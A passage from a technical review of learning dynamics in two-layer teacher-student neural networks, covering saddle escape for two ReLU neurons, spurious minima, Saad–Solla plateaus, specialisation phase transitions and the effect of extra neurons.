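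dŵ_1/dt = 1/(2π|w_1|) · P[(π − θ_1) v_1 + (π − θ_2) v_2 − (π − γ) w_2].

Here θ_1 and θ_2 are the neuron's angles to the two features, and γ is its angle to the other neuron, all in radians. P removes the part of the bracket along w_1, because that part changes only the neuron's length. The second neuron follows the same equation with the two neurons' roles exchanged.

The first two terms in the bracket come from the correlation term of the loss and the third from the interaction term. In high dimensions, a random neuron is nearly perpendicular to both features and to the other neuron, so all three angles are close to π/2. The features then contribute (π/2)(v_1 + v_2), which points exactly along the bisector and has length 2.2 if the features are perpendicular. The other neuron contributes a vector of length (π/2)|w_2|. If the weights have length 0.01, this vector has length 0.016, making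 it about 140 times shorter than the features' contribution.

As a neuron turns, the pull tips towards the nearer feature, because π − θ is larger for the smaller angle. Li and colleagues prove that the features' pull still always turns the neuron towards the bisector, unless the neuron already points along the bisector or in exactly the opposite direction. Even a neuron that starts exactly on feature 1 therefore leaves it. If feature 2 is perpendicular to feature 1, the pull on this neuron is πv_1 + (π/2)v_2, which points 27 degrees away from feature 1 and towards feature 2.

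The factor 1/|w_1| makes short neurons turn quickly. A neuron of length 0.01 initially turns at about 35 radians per unit of time, and one of length 1 at about 0.35. The time the neurons take to align with the bisector is therefore proportional to their initial length, and they are still short when they align.

### Growth along the bisector

Once both neurons lie on the bisector, only their lengths r_1 and r_2 change:

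dr_1/dt = dr_2/dt = r_s − (r_1 + r_2)/2,

where r_s = [(π − φ/2) cos(φ/2) + sin(φ/2)]/π.

The two lengths grow at the same rate, so the difference between them never changes. Their sum approaches 2r_s exponentially and covers 95% of the distance in three units of time. If the lengths start small and similar, both end up close to r_s, which is 0.755 for perpendicular features.

At that point the loss is 0.089, 87% lower than the 0.659 with all weights at zero. Both neurons still compute the same thing.

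The proof of this first phase assumes that the initial weights are small and of comparable length, and that neither neuron starts too close to the direction opposite the bisector. Small Gaussian initial weights meet these conditions with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast as the input dimension grows. The time the neurons take to get within any given small distance of w_1 = w_2 = r_s e₊ has an upper bound that does not depend on the dimension.

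### The saddle and its escape directions

The point w_1 = w_2 = r_s e₊ is a saddle. To see which directions lead away from it, suppose both neurons move sideways by a small distance δ, either in the same direction or in opposite directions.

The first neuron's interaction with itself pulls it back with strength δ/2. The second neuron's push on the first also changes by δ/2. If both neurons moved the same way, this change adds to the backward pull, for a total of δ. If they moved opposite ways, it acts outwards and cancels the backward pull exactly, leaving only the change in the target's pull. That change is outwards in every sideways direction, but stronger in some than in others.

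The target's pull on the weight vector is

[(π − θ_1) v_1 + (π − θ_2) v_2 + (sin θ_1 + sin θ_2) ŵ_1]/(2π).

Its last part points along the neuron's own direction. When the neuron tilts, this part tilts too, and it pushes the neuron further out with strength δ sin(φ/2)/(π r_s), whichever way the neuron moved. If the neuron moved along the splitting direction, the angles change as well. The neuron is now closer to one feature and further from the other, so the first two parts shift towards the nearer feature. This adds a second push, which comes to exactly the same amount, δ sin(φ/2)/(π r_s). A move out of the plane of the features leaves both angles unchanged to first order and gets no second push. A split inside the plane therefore grows at the rate

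μ = 2 sin(φ/2)/(π r_s),

and a split outside it at half that rate.

For perpendicular features the growth rates are as follows. A negative rate means that the displacement dies away.

| Direction of the displacement | Both neurons the same way | The two neurons opposite ways |
|---|---|---|
| Along the bisector | −1.00 | 0 |
| Along the splitting direction | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| Out of the plane of the features | −0.70 | +0.30 |

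The first row contains a zero because two ReLU neurons with the same direction act like one neuron with their combined length, so lengthening one and shortening the other by the same amount doesn't change the network's output. All the positive rates are in the last column, so the pair can leave the saddle only by separating.

Splits grow exponentially, and a split along e₋ grows at twice the rate of an out-of-plane split, so it grows 100-fold in the time the other grows 10-fold. This is why the neurons usually separate towards the features, even though there are d − 2 out-of-plane directions and only one along e₋.

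Li and colleagues' formulas also show how the angle between the features affects the saddle.

| Angle between the features | Length of each neuron | Share of the initial loss remaining | In-plane rate μ | Time for a split to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.755 | 13% | 0.60 | 7.7 |
| 60° | 0.881 | 3.6% | 0.36 | 12.7 |
| 30° | 0.968 | 0.4% | 0.17 | 27.0 |

The closer the features are, the lower the loss at the saddle and the longer the neurons stay there. When the features are 30 degrees apart, a training run stopped at 99.6% of the possible improvement could still have two identical neurons.

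### Why the correlation loss never splits the neurons

The rate μ comes entirely from the target's pull, but the neurons still need the interaction term to separate, because under the correlation loss alone, a neuron near the bisector keeps growing longer while its sideways part grows only in proportion to the length raised to the power μ. For perpendicular features, a neuron that becomes 100 times longer has a sideways part about 16 times larger, so its angle to the bisector shrinks to about a sixth of its original size. Rescaling the neuron to length 1 does not change this angle.

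The interaction term stops the growth in length once the pair reproduces the part of the target that lies along the bisector. It also pushes the neurons outward, cancelling each one's pull back towards the bisector. With the length fixed, the angle grows as the sideways part grows.

A single neuron trained on the squared loss would stay on the bisector. It would grow to length 2r_s, where the target's sideways push has a rate of 0.30 for perpendicular features, less than the 0.50 rate of the pull back toward the bisector. The second neuron makes this position unstable.

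The correlation loss can separate two neurons only if the angle between the features is large enough. Li and colleagues find that the bisector is the loss's unique minimum up to about 127.5 degrees, and beyond that it is not even a local minimum. At this threshold μ equals 1, so the sideways part grows as fast as the length.

### All the stationary points

The bisector saddle might not be the only place where training can stall. A stationary point is any pair of weight vectors at which the gradient is zero. If it is a local minimum with a loss above the best possible value, it is a spurious minimum, and gradient flow that comes close enough to it never leaves. Li and colleagues classify every stationary point at which neither weight vector is zero. These points fall into three groups:

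- the global minimum, with one neuron on each feature;
- saddles inside the plane of the features, with both neurons on the line through the bisector;
- saddles outside the plane, with the two neurons as mirror images on either side of it.

The in-plane saddles take three forms. For perpendicular features the full list is:

| Stationary point | Position of the neurons | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | One on each feature | 0 |
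| In-plane saddle | Both along the bisector, lengths adding up to 1.511 | 0.089 |
| In-plane saddle | Both opposite to the bisector, lengths adding up to 0.097 | 0.657 |
| In-plane saddle | One along the bisector with length 1.511, one opposite with length 0.097 | 0.086 |
| Out-of-plane saddle | Both with length 0.847, each 29° from the bisector, on opposite sides of the plane | 0.074 |

At each saddle the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, so none of them is a spurious minimum. The pair would reach an out-of-plane saddle if it left the bisector in a direction perpendicular to the plane of the two features. The loss there is slightly lower than at the bisector saddle, but each neuron still overlaps equally with the two features. These saddles exist only if the input has at least three dimensions, and there is one for every direction perpendicular to the plane, up to exchanging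 the neurons.

The proof reduces the number of dimensions. The features lie in a plane, so outside that plane the only forces on a neuron come from the two neurons. For those forces to balance, the neurons' components orthogonal to the plane must lie along a single line, which leaves three dimensions. Li and colleagues then show that if either neuron is outside the plane, neither has any component along the splitting direction. The remaining cases are all two-dimensional, and they solve each one.

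This settles most of Tian's 2017 conjecture that the two-neuron problem has no spurious minima. Tian's argument relied on an inequality he checked only numerically, and did not cover pairs with one neuron between the features and one outside. In 2018 Wu, Luo and Lee proved the conjecture for perpendicular features and weight vectors of length 1. Li and colleagues' theorem allows any lengths and any angle up to 90 degrees. The conjecture remains open for obtuse angles.

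Even without spurious minima, gradient flow can fail by converging to a saddle. If the two neurons start out equal, they stay equal and never specialise. Li and colleagues prove that for almost every pair of initial weight vectors, of any size, gradient flow converges to the solution with one neuron on each feature. The exceptions have zero volume, so random initialisation picks one with probability zero. Part of the proof deals with weight vectors that shrink to zero, where the loss is not smooth and the classification does not apply. The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes, and a pair that starts very close to an exception can stay near a saddle for an arbitrarily long time.

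### How long the split takes

The time the pair spends near the saddle depends on how far apart the neurons are when they arrive. Let r_init be their average initial length and a_init their initial distance apart along the splitting direction. During the growth phase the length increases from r_init to about 1, and the gap along e₋ grows in proportion to the length raised to the power μ. The gap on arrival is therefore about a_init/r_init^μ. From then on it grows exponentially at the rate μ, so the time until the neurons have visibly separated is

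T = (1/μ) log(r_init^μ / a_init),

up to an error that stays bounded as the dimension grows.

If every initial weight is an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, then r_init is about σ√d and a_init is about σ. This gives

T = (1/μ − 1) log(1/σ) + ½ log d,

again up to a bounded error. For perpendicular features the first coefficient is 0.68. Going from 100 to 10,000 input dimensions adds about 2.3 units of time, and making the initial weights 100 times smaller adds about 3.1.

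For example, with d = 1,000 and σ = 0.0001, the weight vectors start with length 0.003 and are about 0.0001 apart along e₋. By the time they are near the saddle, their length has grown about 240-fold and the gap about 26-fold, to 0.0026. This growth phase takes about three units of time, and the gap then takes roughly six more to reach 0.1, so the pair spends longer near the saddle than on the way to it.

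Li and colleagues prove the formula for T assuming that the two neurons start with comparable lengths, that both have a positive overlap with the bisector, and that they start on opposite sides of it along the splitting direction. The initial gap must also not be unusually small. A random start meets the overlap and opposite-side conditions only one time in eight, since each neuron has an even chance of a positive overlap and the pair has an even chance of starting on opposite sides.

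The weights must also start small, with σ well below 1/d, because the neurons can split in many directions outside the plane as well as within it. The combined out-of-plane differences start at about σ√d, far larger than the in-plane gap of about σ. But they grow at half the rate, so their square grows about as fast as the in-plane gap, and the ratio of that square to the gap stays near σ²d/σ = σd. If σd is small, the out-of-plane part is still small when the neurons separate in the plane. In the example above, σd is 0.1.

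A separate theorem covers the half of random starts in which the neurons begin on opposite sides of the bisector along e₋. They stay on opposite sides throughout training, and their out-of-plane differences never exceed a fixed multiple of the in-plane gap, so the pair keeps a minimum distance from every out-of-plane saddle. The multiple depends on the starting point and can be large.

Simulations suggest that the formula also holds in cases the proof doesn't cover. They used random initial weights with σ = 0.0001 and five runs for each dimension d and angle. The time to separate grew linearly with log d, with fitted slopes between 0.48 and 0.55, compared with the predicted 0.5. The time from separation to the final solution hardly depended on d. Li and colleagues list proving the result with high probability for random initial weights as an open problem.

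### What the two-neuron result leaves out

The log d in the formula measures training time under gradient flow, which averages exactly over all inputs. It does not measure how many examples online SGD would need, and noise in single-example gradients could hide or enlarge the small in-plane gap. The equations for the angles also assume Gaussian inputs.

The separation into a fast direction and a slow one also requires the target's two features to have equal output weights. If their weights c_1 and c_2 differ, exchanging the features changes the target, and the splitting direction gains a degree-1 term with coefficient sin(φ/2)(c_1 − c_2)/2. Training the student's output weights would add two more variables, which the theorems do not cover.

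### Spurious minima from six neurons upwards

The most serious limit is the number of neurons. Safran and Shamir (2017) found in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that gradient descent can get stuck permanently when there are more neurons. They used the same kind of target with k perpendicular features and ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each network size. The table shows how often it ended in a spurious minimum.

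| Features | As many neurons as features | One extra neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | none found | none found |
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With two or more extra neurons, they found no spurious minima in networks of up to 20 neurons. The initial weight vectors had length about 1, so the percentages may differ for small initial weights.

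A computer search cannot land exactly on a point where the gradient is zero, so Safran and Shamir added a proof. At each candidate point, they used arithmetic with guaranteed precision to bound the gradient, the curvature and how fast the curvature changes. If the gradient is tiny and the loss curves upwards in every direction, a true local minimum must lie very close by. This proved that spurious minima exist when the student and the target have the same number of neurons, for every number from 6 to 20. The minima persist in any higher input dimension, and for nearly all randomly drawn features if the dimension is high enough. Nobody found any for three, four or five neurons, but the search does not prove that there are none.

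The six-neuron minimum, which has a loss of 0.025, shows how a network gets stuck. Five of the neurons have specialised almost perfectly, each with an overlap of 0.99 with a different feature. The sixth points away from the remaining feature, with an overlap of −0.60. Each of the other five points slightly towards that feature, with an overlap of 0.31.

The arrangement works because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z. A neuron that points backwards along a feature v computes the right function except for a missing linear term, v · x, which the other neurons can supply by leaning towards v. Each of them is active on half of the inputs, so a lean of size ε supplies about half of ε v · x, and the leans must add up to about 2. Many neurons can share this total with only a small distortion to each, but in a network of two, the other neuron would have to do all the leaning, which would ruin its fit to its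 own feature. This is consistent with the two-neuron classification, where the only stationary point with one neuron pointing forwards and one backwards is a saddle.

Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, derived formulas for this arrangement at any size. For large k, each specialised neuron leans towards the neglected feature by about 2/k, and the loss is about 0.30/k. The formulas are also defined when k is not a whole number, so they could calculate that the arrangement changes from a saddle into a minimum at k ≈ 5.71, which agrees with the first minima appearing at six neurons. They also proved that such minima exist for nine or more features when the output weights are trainable, so fixing the output weights is not what creates them.

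Larger networks can have several backward neurons at once. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) classify the minima by their number of backward neurons. They solved the equations for the overlaps from 10,000 random starts with 17 neurons and 17 features, and the final losses clustered tightly around a few separate values, one for each number of backward neurons. When more neurons are backward, the rest must compensate more, and past some number the arrangement becomes unstable.

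Adding neurons removes many of these spurious minima. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding a few can turn several symmetric families of them into saddles. But Huang and colleagues find that minima with more backward neurons can remain when neurons are added, although a much larger share of runs then reaches the global minimum.

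## The plateau in larger networks and the weight components orthogonal to the features

A complete list of stationary points is hard to obtain for more than two neurons. In 1995, Saad and Solla avoided this problem by working with differential equations for the overlaps under online SGD when the input dimension is very large. These equations describe how long neurons stay alike, what separates them, and how the weight components orthogonal to the features affect the error.

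In the main case, the student has m neurons and the target has m perpendicular features of unit length. The activation function is the error function, and all output weights are 1.

### Equations for the overlaps

After each example, online SGD adds (η/d) δ_i x to the weight vector w_i. Here η is the learning rate, d is the input dimension, and

δ_i = σ′(w_i · x) (y(x) − f(x))

is the network's error on that example times the slope of the neuron's activation function. The step changes the overlap R_in by (η/d) δ_i (v_n · x). With time t defined as the number of examples divided by d, averaging these small changes gives, for very large d,

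dR_in/dt = η E[δ_i (v_n · x)],

dQ_ik/dt = η E[δ_i (w_k · x)] + η E[δ_k (w_i · x)] + η² E[δ_i δ_k].

According to the first equation, a neuron's overlap with a feature grows if the network's output tends to be too low when the neuron is sensitive and the input extends along that feature. The first two terms of the second equation describe changes in the overlap between two neurons in the same way, with one term for each neuron's movement.

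The η² term comes from both neurons moving at once. The inner product of their steps is (η²/d²) δ_i δ_k |x|², and |x|² is close to d for Gaussian inputs, so this term is of the same order in d as the others. The equation for R has no such term because the features do not move.

Each δ_i contains y − f, so every average splits into a pull from each feature and a push from each neuron. Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, give these averages in closed form. For any two vectors p and q,

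E[σ′(w_i · x) (p · x) σ(q · x)] = (2/π) · [(p · q)(1 + Q_ii) − (w_i · p)(w_i · q)] / [(1 + Q_ii) √((1 + Q_ii)(1 + |q|²) − (w_i · q)²)].

With p = v_n, the pull on R_in is the sum of the terms with q set to each feature, and the push, which is subtracted, is the sum of the terms with q set to each neuron. Three neurons and three features give 15 equations, however many weights the network has.

### The symmetric plateau

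Saad and Solla solved the equations for three neurons with η = 0.1. The neurons' overlaps with all three features quickly became almost equal, and the error stopped falling. Much later, each neuron specialised on a different feature, and the error fell to zero.

To find the resting point behind this plateau, they dropped the η² term and looked for a solution in which all neurons have the same squared length Q, the same overlap C with one another and the same overlap R with every feature. It is

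Q = C = 1/(2m − 1), R = 1/√(m(2m − 1)),

and its generalisation error is

ε* = (m/π) [π/6 − m arcsin(1/(2m))].

The weight vectors are identical because Q = C, and they lie entirely inside the feature span because Q = mR². They all point along the average of the features.

| Neurons and features | Q and C | R | Plateau error | Share of initial error | Time constant τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.408 | 0.0116 | 3.5% | 15.2/η |
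| 3 | 0.200 | 0.258 | 0.0203 | 4.1% | 21.7/η |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.073 | 0.0745 | 4.5% | 65.9/η |

The initial error here is the error of a network with all its weights at zero. For three neurons, the formula gives 0.0203, the value that Saad and Solla report. As m grows, the share of the initial error that remains approaches 1 − 3/π, or about 4.5%. This equals the share of the error function's average square that comes from terms above degree 1. A large network on the plateau has therefore learned the linear part of the target and almost nothing else.

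### What separates the neurons

For two neurons, we can read the cause of the separation directly from the equations. Suppose neuron 1 has a small lead r for feature 1, so its overlaps with features 1 and 2 are 0.408 + r and 0.408 − r, and neuron 2 has the same lead for feature 2. The table splits the rate of change, per unit of learning rate, of neuron 1's overlap with feature 1 into its sources.

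| Source | Rate with no lead | Change in the rate per unit of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Pull of the target | +0.302 | −0.181 |
| Neuron 1's interaction with itself | −0.151 | −0.370 |
| Push from neuron 2 | −0.151 | +0.616 |
| Total | 0 | +0.066 |

With no lead, the pull and the pushes cancel. Once there is a lead, only neuron 2 makes it grow, because neuron 2 has turned away from feature 1 and so accounts for less of the target there, leaving more for neuron 1 to fit. If both neurons leaned towards feature 1 instead, neuron 2's push would oppose the lean, which would decay at the rate 0.92η.

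The target's pull opposes the lead because the error function saturates. As a neuron's weight vector grows, it gains less and less from the target, so the pull includes a component that points against the weight vector. For the two ReLU neurons, the corresponding component pointed outwards.

A linear activation function would make the total exactly zero, because the output of a linear network depends only on the sum of its weight vectors, and opposite leads leave that sum unchanged. The separation therefore relies on the error function's terms of degree 3 and above. These terms are small, so the total is only 0.066.

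The lead grows in proportion to e^(t/τ), where τ = 15.2/η for two neurons. With more neurons, each one's overlap with a single feature rises by r while its overlaps with the others fall by r/(m − 1), and

τ = (π/(2mη)) (2m − 1)^(1/2) (2m + 1)^(3/2).

For large m this is about 2πm/η, so doubling the numbers of neurons and features roughly doubles the time constant.

The loss barely changes as the neurons begin to separate, because the lead has no first-order effect on the error. When two neurons have reached overlaps of 0.51 and 0.31 with their favoured and neglected features, the error is still 0.0104, only about a tenth below its plateau value.

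How long the plateau lasts also depends on the initial lead. In *Transient dynamics of on-line learning in two-layered neural networks*, Biehl, Riegler and Wöhler derived an approximate formula in 1996, which Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, adapt. If the weight vectors start with length s, their overlaps with the features are about s/√d, and the plateau lasts about

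τ [ln(√d/s) + D],

where D is a constant of order 1. For two neurons and η = 0.1, raising the input dimension from 100 to 10,000 adds about 350 units of time. At d = 10,000 that is 3.5 million examples.

Once the neurons have separated, each neuron's overlap with its own feature rises to 1 and its overlaps with the other features fall to 0. The overlaps between neurons disappear later, and the weight vectors grow to length 1. Saad and Solla find that the error then decays exponentially if the learning rate is below about 5.4/m. Above that limit the specialised solution is unstable, so a student that gets past the plateau still cannot converge to it.

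### The weight components outside the feature span

The resting point describes infinitely small steps. In the three-neuron run with η = 0.1, the overlap between different neurons matched the predicted 0.2, but their squared lengths stayed higher. Saad and Solla traced the difference to components orthogonal to every feature. On the plateau, each weight vector has the form

w_i = R(v_1 + … + v_m) + w_i^⊥.

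All neurons have the same weight component inside the feature span, so they differ only in their orthogonal components. These are typically uncorrelated between neurons, so the gap between Q and C is the squared length of the orthogonal component, Δ = |w_i^⊥|².

These components make each neuron respond to parts of the input that have no effect on the target, which adds noise to the output. For small Δ the error on the plateau becomes

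ε = ε* + (m/π) √((2m − 1)/(2m + 1)) Δ.

For two neurons, the coefficient of Δ is 0.49, so the error doubles at Δ = 0.024, which is only 7% of the squared length inside the span. For three neurons, the coefficient is 0.81, and the error doubles at Δ = 0.025.

The formula assumes that the orthogonal components are uncorrelated. If two neurons had exactly opposite ones, the resulting changes in their outputs would cancel to first order, and the term in Δ would vanish. Nothing in the linearised equations removes these opposite components, so they decay only through weaker, higher-order effects and can survive for a long time on the plateau.

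Neurons start with weight components orthogonal to the features, and online SGD can maintain them. Each step moves a weight vector along the latest example, and nearly all of that example's length lies outside the span of the features. With infinitely small steps these movements average out, but with finite steps their squares accumulate, and the η² term represents this accumulation.

Saad and Solla observed that Δ increases with the learning rate, and that very small learning rates tend to eliminate it. Because τ is proportional to 1/η, cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the plateau but makes it last ten times as long. A network with a lower plateau can therefore specialise later than one with a higher plateau.

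### Inputs of finite dimension

The equations are exact only for infinite input dimension. In *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks*, Barber, Saad and Sollich (1996) calculated the leading corrections for small learning rates and found that the random deviations are largest when the neurons begin to specialise. On the plateau, a small chance difference can determine which neuron specialises on which feature.

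The size of the correction depends strongly on the starting weights. In an example where two neurons learned a single feature, an input dimension above about 25η kept the correction to the error below 10% when the neurons started out clearly different. When they started out more symmetric and went through a long plateau, the dimension had to exceed about 50,000η to keep it below 10%, which is 5,000 for η = 0.1.

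For two neurons and two features, they also worked out which overlaps fluctuate together. As the symmetry broke, the two neurons' overlaps with the same feature became strongly anticorrelated, while the neurons' lengths and mutual overlap contributed little to these fluctuations. This agrees with the pattern of opposite leads.

Barber and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss to encourage the neurons to have different lengths. In the two-neuron, one-feature example, the penalty removed the plateau and sped up training. But when the features all have the same length, it prevents the student from reaching the exact solution, so one has to weaken it as training proceeds.

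### Inputs with unequal variances

Real data usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Worschech and Rosenow model this with Gaussian inputs whose variance takes L distinct values, the l-th proportional to 1/l^(1+b) for some b > 0. Each value applies to the same number of directions, and the average variance is 1. The features are random directions, so each has components along both high-variance and low-variance directions.

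Increasing L shortens the plateau, and in one simulation with two neurons the plateau disappeared once L was large enough. For large m and L, they find that the escape time is proportional to m²/(ηL). It grows with m² instead of m because they scale down the network's output, which reduces the effective learning rate by a factor of m.

The plateau shortens because the average squared variance grows in proportion to L when the average variance is fixed. Neurons can separate quickly along the few directions with very large variance. For b = 1 and L = 100, the average squared variance is about 40 times its value for equal variances. The formula then gives an escape about 40 times faster, ignoring the random correlations between features that such data create.

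Unequal variances help the neurons specialise, but they slow the final approach to the solution. Low-variance directions contribute little to the gradient, so the network learns them late. Over a long stretch of training, the error therefore falls as t^(−b/(1+b)) instead of exponentially. For b = 1, halving the error takes four times as much training.

### Learning the subspace while the loss is flat

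The loss can be flat even when the neurons are not near a symmetric resting point. In *Awakening of the Buddha*, Kumar (2026) studies the plateau at the start of training from small weights, where the loss is still close to that of a network that outputs zero. A neuron's output is proportional to both its output weight and its weight vector, so making all the weights 100 times smaller makes the output 10,000 times smaller. The neurons can therefore turn a long way before the loss changes noticeably.

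Kumar proves this for ReLU networks in which gradient descent on the population loss trains all the weights and biases. The target is a sum of cubic or similar functions of r perpendicular features. Kumar measures progress by comparing the span of the r input directions to which the network's output is most sensitive with the span of the features. The score is the squared cosine of the largest angle between these two subspaces, so it is high only if the network's r directions cover the whole feature span. With high probability, the score rises by at least 0.5 while the loss stays near its initial value of 1.

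A second measurement tests whether the hidden neurons have become more useful. Kumar freezes them before and during the plateau and fits new output weights each time, under the same size limits. The refitted network's error falls by more than 0.399, although the original network's loss hardly changes.

The subspace result goes further than Saad and Solla's plateau, where the weight vectors all lie along the average of the features, so the network has found one direction out of m. Kumar's targets have no degree-1 part, so nothing draws the neurons to that average.

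Neurons can find the subspace without specialising. In one experiment, 32 neurons learned the product SiLU(x_1) · x_2, where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Within 200 updates, the average alignment score over 50 runs rose from 0.028 to 0.986, and the error of the refitted network fell from 0.829 to 0.455, while the loss was still near 1. But many neurons pointed in directions that mixed x_1 and x_2. The theorem does not cover this product, and its requirements on width and initial weights are too extreme for practical networks.

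### Fixed datasets: gradual and sudden specialisation

With a fixed dataset, whether neurons specialise depends on the number of examples as well as the training time. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, 1998) studies this with statistical physics. It models training as a noisy search that has reached equilibrium, where the probability of a set of weights is proportional to exp(−β × total training error). A small β means a high temperature, which is equivalent to a lot of noise. All weight vectors have length 1.

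Let R be each neuron's overlap with its own feature and S its overlap with each of the others. Specialisation then means R > S. In the high-temperature limit, the equilibrium minimises

α m ε − s,

where ε is the generalisation error, α is β times the number of examples per weight, and s is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with the given overlaps. Far more settings are unspecialised than specialised, so s dominates when data are scarce. With enough data, the error term outweighs it.

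For two neurons, specialisation begins at α ≈ 23.7 and develops gradually. The difference between R and S grows as the square root of the distance from that point. With three or more neurons, specialisation appears abruptly. For five neurons, a specialised state first appears as a local minimum at α ≈ 44.3 and becomes the best state at 46.6. The unspecialised state remains a local minimum until 62.8, so between 46.6 and 62.8 training can remain stuck in it even though the specialised state is better.

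This range widens quickly as the network grows. For large m, the specialised state is best above α ≈ 69, while the unspecialised state persists up to α = 4πm. At a given temperature, the number of examples needed to make the specialised state best grows in proportion to m, but the number needed to keep the network from getting trapped in the unspecialised state grows in proportion to m².

Biehl and colleagues attribute the difference between networks with two neurons and larger ones to symmetry. With two neurons, exchanging R and S only renumbers the neurons, so R > S and S > R are equally good. With three or more, the state in which a neuron favours one feature differs from the state in which it avoids one, and this allows a sudden jump.

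Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, confirm the jump in specialisation for S-shaped activation functions but find that ReLU neurons specialise gradually at any network size. The ReLU transition occurs at α ≈ 6.1 for two neurons and approaches 2π, about 6.28, as the number of neurons grows. These values are not comparable with those for the error function, because α depends on the scaling of the activation function.

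Oostwal and colleagues also found an anti-specialised state, with R < S, which is missing from the 1998 paper. With error function activations and three or more neurons, this state replaces the unspecialised state as a poor local minimum and persists however large the dataset is. With ReLU, it performs almost as well as specialisation, and exactly as well in the limit of infinitely many neurons. This is the arrangement from the previous section in which some neurons point backward and the others supply the missing linear part. Low error on new data therefore does not prove that the neurons in a large ReLU network point towards the features.

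Later calculations remove the high-temperature assumption for very large hidden layers. *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* finds that the transition for S-shaped units is still a jump. For ReLU, Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, find a gradual transition when the number of examples per weight reaches

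2π/β + (π − 2)/2.

Without noise, β is infinite and the threshold is about 0.57 examples per weight. The result describes the equilibrium, so it does not guarantee that gradient descent specialises with so few examples. The derivation uses the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique for averaging over random datasets, and relies on a symmetry assumption whose stability the paper does not test.

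### Orthogonal components in very wide networks

Fixing the length of the weight vectors, as these equilibrium studies do, forces unspecialised neurons to keep large orthogonal components. In a large network, each of these neurons has an overlap of about 1/m with every feature, so only about 1/m of its squared length lies inside the feature span. The neurons' orthogonal components nearly add up to zero, which cancels their linear effect on the output but not their nonlinear effect. With the error function as the activation and the output divided by √m, the error of the unspecialised state approaches 0.0150. On Saad and Solla's plateau, where the neurons can shorten and lose these components, the same scaling gives 0.0075.

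Additional neurons average out this nonlinear noise. Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, describe ReLU networks from narrow ones to those with more neurons than input dimensions. They replace the individual overlaps, which would outnumber the weights in very wide networks, with three totals. For m neurons and M features, with M large but far below d, their formula puts the plateau at about

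0.045 (1 + M/m).

The error is therefore 0.091 when the numbers match and falls towards 0.045 as neurons are added. The remaining 0.045 comes from the part of the target that no linear function can reproduce. The transition to specialisation stays near α = 2π at all these widths.

Afanah and Rosenow's results change when the number of features is a sizeable fraction of the input dimension d. If m = M = 0.1d, the error falls smoothly, without a sharp transition. If m = M = d, the error stays at about 0.011 however much data the network has, and they conclude that the weight vectors remain effectively random.

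That conclusion is doubtful, because the approximation cannot distinguish random neurons from specialised ones when the features span the whole input space. The squares of a neuron's overlaps then add up to its squared length whichever way it points, so all three totals are the same for a random student as for a perfect copy of the teacher. The approximate formula gives an error of 0.011 even for the perfect copy, whose true error is zero.

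## When there are more neurons than features, or fewer

Extra neurons make it more likely that every feature ends up with a neuron, as we saw from the M log M count for the correlation loss. With this surplus, training has three possible outcomes. The overlap matrices below show each outcome for four neurons and two perpendicular features, with the error function as the activation. Each pair of numbers gives a neuron's overlaps with feature 1 and feature 2.

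| | Silent spares | Duplicates | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.41, 0.41 |
| Neuron 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.41, 0.41 |
| Neuron 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.41, 0.41 |
| Neuron 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.41, 0.41 |
| Output weight of each neuron | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generalisation error | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

In the first outcome, two neurons produce the entire output, and the weight vectors of the other two have shrunk to zero. In the second, two neurons represent each feature, and each supplies half of that feature's contribution. In the third, all four neurons point along the average of the features, and the error stays at its plateau value.

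The activation function limits which of these outcomes can fit the target exactly. If every output weight is 1, two copies of an error-function neuron produce twice the required output, and shortening their weight vectors changes the shape of the response. Spare neurons must therefore be silent or cancel one another in opposite pairs. ReLU neurons can split a feature between them, because halving a weight vector halves the output. Two ReLU neurons with overlaps of 0.7 and 0.3 with the same feature reproduce it exactly. With a linear activation, even complete sharing is exact, because the output depends only on the sum of the weight vectors.

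### Width and the final error

Goldt and colleagues measured how spare neurons affect the error when the labels contain noise. They added independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the teacher's output and ran online SGD until the error settled. Students with spare neurons eventually reach zero error without noise, but with noise, every example pushes the weights slightly the wrong way, and the error settles at a level that depends on the number of neurons.

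They first trained only the weight vectors and kept all output weights at 1. For the error function and a small learning rate η, the final error is

ε = (σ²η/2π)(L + M/√3),

where M is the number of features and L the number of spare neurons. A spare neuron therefore adds about 1.7 times as much error as a working one. Its weights hover near zero, where the error function is steepest, so the same jitter in the weights changes the output more. For a target with two features, going from two neurons to five multiplies the final error by 3.6.

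The final error also grew with width in linear networks, which cannot specialise, and in experiments with ReLU networks. The increase persisted when Goldt and colleagues used small batches of examples or replaced the Gaussian inputs with images of handwritten digits. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, never helped a student with spare neurons. Such students reached the lowest error only on small fixed datasets.

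Training the output weights as well changed the result.

| Activation function | Final error with more neurons, weight vectors trained | Final error with more neurons, both layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Error function | rises | falls |
| ReLU | rises | stays constant |
| Linear | rises | stays constant |

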